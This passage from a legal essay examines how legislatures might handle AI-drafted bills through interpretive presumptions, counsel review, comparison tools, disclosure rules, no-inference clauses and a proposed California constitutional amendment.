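Judges in some states have less freedom to adjust the surplusage canon because the legislature has enacted it. Section 645.16 of the Minnesota Statutes directs courts to construe every law, if possible, to give effect to all its provisions, and the next section adds a presumption that the legislature intends the entire statute to be effective and certain. Section 311.021 of the Texas Government Code contains a similar presumption.

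These provisions apply whoever drafted the text. A Minnesota judge who learned that a chatbot had written "care and support", the phrase in *Nelson*, would still have to try to give both words an effect, because section 645.16 applies whether or not anyone chose the words. But the presumptions refer to the legislature's intention, so a litigant could argue that a prompt record rebuts them. That argument is an inference, and a court could answer that the legislature intended the whole statute to be effective when it voted for it.

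The acts give judges some leeway when a statute contains unnecessary words. Minnesota requires judges to give every word an effect only "if possible," which is similar to the Supreme Court's approach in *Marx*. Both states also tell courts to presume that the legislature wants a reasonable result. Neither act has a general rule that a change of word changes the meaning, so a judge in either state could discount "motor" in section 2 without disobeying the legislature.

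Under Minnesota's act, if the state's highest court has interpreted the language of a law, courts presume that the legislature intends the same interpretation in later laws on the same subject. When a model reproduces that language in a later bill on that subject, the presumption applies even if the sponsor has never heard of the earlier cases.

Courts do not always follow a legislature's instructions on how to interpret statutes. The Texas code lets judges consult legislative history even when a statute is unambiguous, but the state's highest criminal court refused to do so for clear statutes in *Boykin v. State* (1991). Some judges consider it their own responsibility to decide how to interpret statutes.

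A legislature can also settle the meaning of common words in advance. In the Dictionary Act, Congress defined "vehicle" to include every contrivance for transport on land. If the parks bill were a federal law, the city could use that definition against the cyclist without relying on the word "motor". General definitions take little effort to write and reduce the number of cases that depend on a contrast in wording. But a model that has not seen them will use the ordinary meaning, and so will most staffers.

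### Review by counsel and automated checks

A legislature that wants the presumptions to be accurate can have its own drafting office handle every bill, as Wisconsin does. Halpern estimated that nine in ten bills introduced in the House of Representatives go no further, so fully reviewing all of them would waste most of the effort. If the House drafting office reviewed only the rest, it would have about 1,050 bills in a two-year Congress, based on the number introduced in 2023 and 2024. That is 13 or 14 for each of its 78 attorneys.

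Those bills tend to be long, however, and many amendments arrive too late for careful reading. One remedy is to review the text after the House votes and before the Senate acts. The House often authorises its Clerk to correct section numbers, punctuation and cross-references in a bill it has passed. The Clerk could use that power to repair a reference to a missing section, but not to choose between "vehicle" and "motor vehicle", because that choice could change the law. Guaranteeing later review might also encourage offices to submit rougher drafts, because somebody else would fix them.

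Software can make reviewing bills less work. *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs to Support and Monitor Legislative Systems* (2024) describes a platform that collects proposals pending in the Italian parliament so that users can analyse and improve the text before it becomes law. It also suggests similar existing laws, which would help with the common problem of drafting a provision without seeing the statutes around it. The aim is to make legislation less ambiguous and less complex.

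The House has a more limited tool in its Comparative Print Suite, which staff throughout the chamber can use. It makes three kinds of comparison:

- between two versions of a bill;
- between current law and the law as a bill would amend it; and
- between a bill and the same bill with proposed amendments.

Comparing versions of a bill would reveal if a chatbot had altered a distant section while making a requested edit. Comparing the bill with current law would show where a new section would sit in an existing Act, but a reader might still miss that the Act defines "employee" several pages earlier to include contractors.

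The suite could also list every term in the new text that the existing Act defines. Ordinary word matching could do this, and the sponsor of the section on uniforms would learn that it covered contractors. A second list could contain possible synonyms, such as "vehicle" and "motor vehicle", for a lawyer to accept or change. Both ideas are inferences from the mistakes that models and people make, not published proposals.

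If the office saved the lawyer's answers, the list could also help a court. Suppose the checks removed nine out of ten needless changes from spliced drafts, so that 4% of those drafts contained one instead of 40%. Using the earlier invented figures, a surviving change would then have an 85% chance of being deliberate, compared with 36% before. A published reason such as "bicycles included in section 1" would be even better evidence. But a hurried lawyer might accept every flagged word, and the record would then make an accident look deliberate.

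### Disclosure

Disclosure rules would take less work than review. Finegold favours them, and Rabanos and Spaić quote him as saying that people may use ChatGPT to write bills "as long as it's clear". Several other lawmakers have voluntarily disclosed that they used AI. According to NPR, New York Assembly member Clyde Vanel said in 2023 that he had used a model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements. The same year, Representative Ro Khanna said he had used ChatGPT for parts of federal legislation.

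A disclosure can easily become separated from the text it describes. Rabanos and Spaić report that a Massachusetts committee incorporated Finegold's bill into a new bill at the end of 2023. A useful rule would therefore attach the disclosure to particular sections and require committees to carry it over whenever they move the text.

If a notice of AI drafting weakened a statute in litigation, sponsors would have a reason to leave it out, and an office that omitted it would seldom be caught. A legislature could forbid courts to consider the notice. Judges would then gain nothing from it, but legislative counsel would know which sections to compare most carefully with the rest of the bill. Judging by these incentives, such a rule would probably lead to more honest disclosure than one meant to inform judges.

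### Clauses that switch off an inference

A legislature unsure of its wording can tell courts not to draw conclusions from it. Congress often does this in tax legislation through a "no inference" clause, which prevents courts from treating a new rule as evidence of what the old law meant. A similar clause in the 1996 Act on prisoners' cases could have prevented the dispute in *Lindh* about the Act's silence on pending cases.

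For the parks bill, the clause might provide that the word "motor" in section 2 does not affect the meaning of "vehicle" elsewhere. But a council member who noticed the problem could define "vehicle" instead. Only a general clause, stating that no change of word in the Act implies a change of meaning, would cover accidental changes that nobody noticed.

A general clause switching off canons would be useful for an Act assembled in a hurry. In a carefully drafted tax Act it would do harm, because courts could no longer infer anything from an expert's switch from "credit" to "deduction" beyond the words' definitions. A chatbot could also add the clause to every bill as a stock phrase, leaving courts no good reason to think the legislature had considered it. Massachusetts's disclosure clause, which assigned blame for errors to the bill's human authors, would not have switched off any canon.

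### California's proposed amendment

The most far-reaching proposal is a constitutional amendment that Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce on December 7, 2026, according to NPR. It is meant to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve it before it went to the voters. Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and that the amendment would not completely ban using AI to draft them.

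Under Krell's proposal, a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it, but Krell did not explain who would decide this or how. Calo, a law professor who is relaxed about AI first drafts that people review, said such a rule must be precise about what people may not use and who may not use it. The known cases show why the rule could be difficult to apply. Kolodin asked ChatGPT for a definition, and several lawyers reviewed it, so a person probably still made the decision. Rosário submitted ChatGPT's proposal unchanged, but he had read it and wanted it to become law. ChatGPT came up with the 30-day deadline, so a court would have to decide whether accepting it involved enough human judgment.

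Proof that a staffer used a chatbot would be harder to obtain than the proof in *Field*. Harlan noted that California courts had begun examining legislative journals after the state adopted a new constitution, so the enrolled bill rule has not always protected California statutes. But a journal lists motions and votes, and would not show whether a staffer used a chatbot. Opponents of any recent law would have reason to demand the staff's records, since success would invalidate the whole law, not just one inference from its wording.

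The amendment would give legislators a strong incentive to read and discuss what they pass. Coglianese worries that they might otherwise stop thinking problems through, and Calo fears that they will never learn to write laws. But Coglianese, who compared AI drafting help to a spell checker, also thinks that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice. Legislators already adopt lobbyists' bills with few changes, and the amendment would invalidate a law if a model had made the decisions in it but not if a lobbyist had made them all.

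California's legislature was less wary in 2023, when it adopted a resolution on regulating AI that had itself been drafted by a model. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the Assembly's vote was unanimous. That resolution only stated the legislature's views, but if a court struck down a tax or a safety rule years after it took effect, people who had relied on it would bear the loss. Harlan had the same concern about the tariff. According to the importers' lawyers, Congress had already repaired the omission in that case by passing the tobacco section as a separate law at its next session.
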